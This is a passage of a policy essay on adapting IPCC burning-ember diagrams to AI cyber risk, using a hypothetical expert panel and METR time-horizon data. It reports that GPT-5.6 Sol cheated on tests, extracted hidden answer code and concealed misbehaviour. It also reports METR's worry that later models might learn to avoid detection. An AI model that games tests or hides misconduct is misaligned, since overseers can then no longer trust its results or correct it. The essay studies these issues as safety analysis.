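Moving a risk out of white is harder to justify for AI than for climate, because the harm is harder to attribute. To attribute a heatwave, scientists can compare simulations of the world with and without human emissions. They cannot do the same for a year of cybercrime with and without AI. Criminals attacked hospitals long before chatbots existed, and an investigator who finds AI-written code does not know whether the attackers could have written it themselves. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic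 data on how common or harmful it is remain limited.

The bar would therefore stay white while the evidence came in. A year's delay in attribution barely changes where the yellow starts for a climate risk, but the best AI models would have improved tenfold in the meantime. Governments that act early instead may lock in measures that do not work, and Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". A panel could keep the 2014 rule and add hatching wherever experts cannot rule out moderate risk, so that readers do not mistake missing evidence for safety.

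Nobody has seen an attack that cut off 500 million people, the level at the top of the bar, and engineers cannot calculate the risk of one from known failure rates, for the reasons Wisakanto and colleagues give. The 2014 rule for purple also requires lasting harm. Deaths are permanent, but operators can usually restore a network, so a panel following the rule might reasonably keep even a deadly cyberattack at red. The invented threshold settles whether such an attack is red or purple only by adding a condition about repairs.

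### Where the experts converge

The panel consists of an investigator who examines attacks on hospitals, a security engineer at a software company and a researcher who studies AI agents. Each privately estimates the time horizon at which the risk changes from undetectable to moderate:

| Expert | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Engineer | 60 hours | 24 hours |
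| Researcher | 16 hours | 20 hours |

The written reasons from round one show that the investigator counted every attack in which she had found AI-written code, while the engineer counted only attacks that would certainly have failed without it. They agree to count an attack if the attackers had never shown the skill to carry it out themselves. The investigator then drops most of her early cases. The engineer reads her files and accepts several he had excluded. The panel places the transition at 16–24 hours, with medium confidence.

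The method works here, much as it did when the land report's panel agreed on what counted as adaptation. Exchanging written reasons showed that the experts agreed about the danger but were using different definitions. Still, at the present pace the best models would pass through this entire transition in about two months, far less time than an investigator needs to finish a case.

### Where they split

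For the change from moderate to high risk, the reasons are of another kind:

| Expert | View of the danger | Round one | Round two | Time until models get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Hospitals and water companies cannot replace old equipment as fast as attackers find holes in it | 80 hours | 100 hours | 5 months |
| Engineer | Defenders will use the same models to find the holes first | 2,000 hours | 1,600 hours | 19 months |
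| Researcher | The worst attacks will come from AI agents that nobody told to attack | No estimate | 400 hours | 12 months |

The last column assumes that the best public models have a horizon of 40 hours, which keeps doubling every 3.6 months. In round two, the investigator and the engineer each move slightly towards the other, because neither is quite certain. They already understand each other's definitions, but they disagree about how quickly organisations repair their systems, and reading each other's reasons does not settle that.

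The researcher refuses to answer in round one because she thinks the danger depends on how developers train and supervise their agents, so it could become high at almost any horizon. In round two the organisers ask for a figure anyway, and she writes 400 hours.

The panel then has to agree on one bar, and it settles on a transition from 100 to 1,600 hours, with low confidence. Because the scale doubles at each step, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is 400 hours. Only the researcher gave that figure, and she did so because the form had a space for an estimate. None of the experts believes that the risk rises gradually around 400 hours.

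The blended colour also hides a conflict over policy. The engineer wants developers to release strong models early and widely, so that defenders can use them. The investigator wants them held back until hospitals have replaced their equipment. The researcher cares less about who gets the models than about whether anyone can stop an agent mid-task. A minister who saw only a long orange blur would probably conclude that the experts were unsure about timing, and might commission more research on it. Measuring how long hospitals take to fix a newly discovered flaw would be more useful, because it could show whether the investigator or the engineer is right.

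The researcher's view is harder to test. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, but said it could become more worried about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either less danger or more, a problem climate scientists do not have with ice sheets.

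The bar has no purple because the investigator and the engineer decline to place it, just as the 2014 team declined to for most of its bars, and the researcher says she would only be guessing.

### Placing a real model on the bar

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also show what happens when someone tries to read the finished bar. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on how METR treats these cases:

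| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Level on the invented bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Undetectable |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Moderate |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Between moderate and high |

METR normally counts cheating as failure and does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its rule on cheating is sensible for most purposes, because a model that steals the answer has not done the work, but doubtful for this risk, because breaking into a protected system to steal something is exactly the skill the bar is meant to track.

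The scoring rule alone changes the horizon at least 24-fold, which is equivalent to more than 16 months of progress. By comparison, the scale of the climate embers shifted by only about 0.08 °C when the IPCC revised its estimate of past warming.

### What the format would add

The experts in the example never had to agree on a probability, and they did not need one for the first transition. This is an advantage in a field where forecasters' estimates of catastrophe differ a hundredfold. But people who cannot agree on a number may not agree on a colour either, as the second transition showed, and the colour makes their disagreement less visible. The coarse probability bands of Wisakanto and colleagues would handle disagreement better, because each expert could choose a different band and their differences would stay on record.

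Five bars side by side would also let readers compare job losses, attacks and loss of control on one page. People who worry about one of these often argue that the others are distractions, and a shared diagram would at least include them all. The weakness is that all five bars would share one scale. Job losses depend on how quickly firms adopt AI and how they reorganise their work, so a horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to them. Each bar could have its own scale, like the sea-level embers, but then readers could no longer draw one line across all five.

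A dated ember would record what experts thought for others to check later, as published forecasts already do. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the upper end of her central range. By early March, one model was at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, which she could judge only because she had published a number and a date. The IPCC's bars have been less useful for this because they mix changes in definitions with changes in evidence. An AI panel could avoid some of that confusion by writing down its definitions at the start and judging old and new evidence separately.

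Paired bars, which show the same risk with and without a safeguard, might be the most useful feature. Suppose the investigator assumes that every hospital can work offline for two weeks, and raises her estimate for high risk from 100 to 400 hours. That is two doublings, or about seven months at the present pace. A health ministry could then compare the cost of the safeguard with the time it gains. The comparison depends on a precise description of the safeguard, because experts would interpret "strong safeguards" differently, as the IPCC's teams did with "high adaptation".

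### Objections and repairs

The most serious objection is that a blended bar can suggest a false consensus, as in the example, where it describes a view that no one holds. Zommers and colleagues report that critics have asked the IPCC to show the full range of judgments and any disagreements. An AI panel could print each expert's estimate as an anonymous mark beside the bar, with a sentence on the view behind it. If the marks fall into separate groups, the panel should draw a bar for each group. Some readers would find this harder to use than a single colour, but they would learn that they have to choose between theories of the danger.

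Defenders of the format can answer part of the complaint about a moving scale. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's reworking of METR's data, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried. However, a plausible error in the human working times could shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but an ember diagram needs the individual horizons.

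METR has also changed how it measures time horizons. In January 2026, it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons (METR, 2026). In March, another METR post (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' results by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

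A practical fix would be to mark well-known models on the bar as fixed reference points. A judgment that moderate risk began at about the level of a particular model would still make sense after METR recalculates the time horizons. The bar should also have an expiry date, because at the present pace an ember more than a year old would describe models with a tenth of the current horizon.

The experts' interests are harder to deal with. Climate panels do not depend on oil companies for their data, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence on AI. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed what it had to leave out. When METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that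 OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, although OpenAI's own review did not change any conclusions.

Excluding company staff from the panel would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would also remove many of the people who know most. A better option would be to let staff submit evidence and answer questions but not place the colours. The panel could also cap its confidence at "low" for any transition judged mainly on evidence outsiders cannot see. Companies that wanted a firmer judgment would then have a reason to publish more.

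The literature is thin as well. The land report's panel started from over 300 journal articles. Much of the work on AI time horizons is on company websites and personal blogs, and most of it measures what models can do, with little on the harm that follows. A panel need not wait for more studies, though that would be the usual scientific response, and the IPCC left embers out of its mountain assessment for lack of them. The panel could draw only the transitions it can support and leave the rest of the bar blank, which would show researchers where studies are missing. In the example, the bar would have a yellow transition, a disputed red one and nothing above it.

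People may also read a threshold as a safe limit. Governments turned the climate debate into limits of 1.5 and 2 °C, although the IPCC had blurred the colours to discourage that. A developer could claim that its model is acceptable because its horizon is still in the yellow. This would be wrong even if the bar were perfectly accurate, because the bar grades the risk to the world when models of that ability are widely available. A single model with poor safeguards can be far more dangerous than its horizon would lead people to expect. The panel could print this warning beside the diagram, but readers may still go by the colour.
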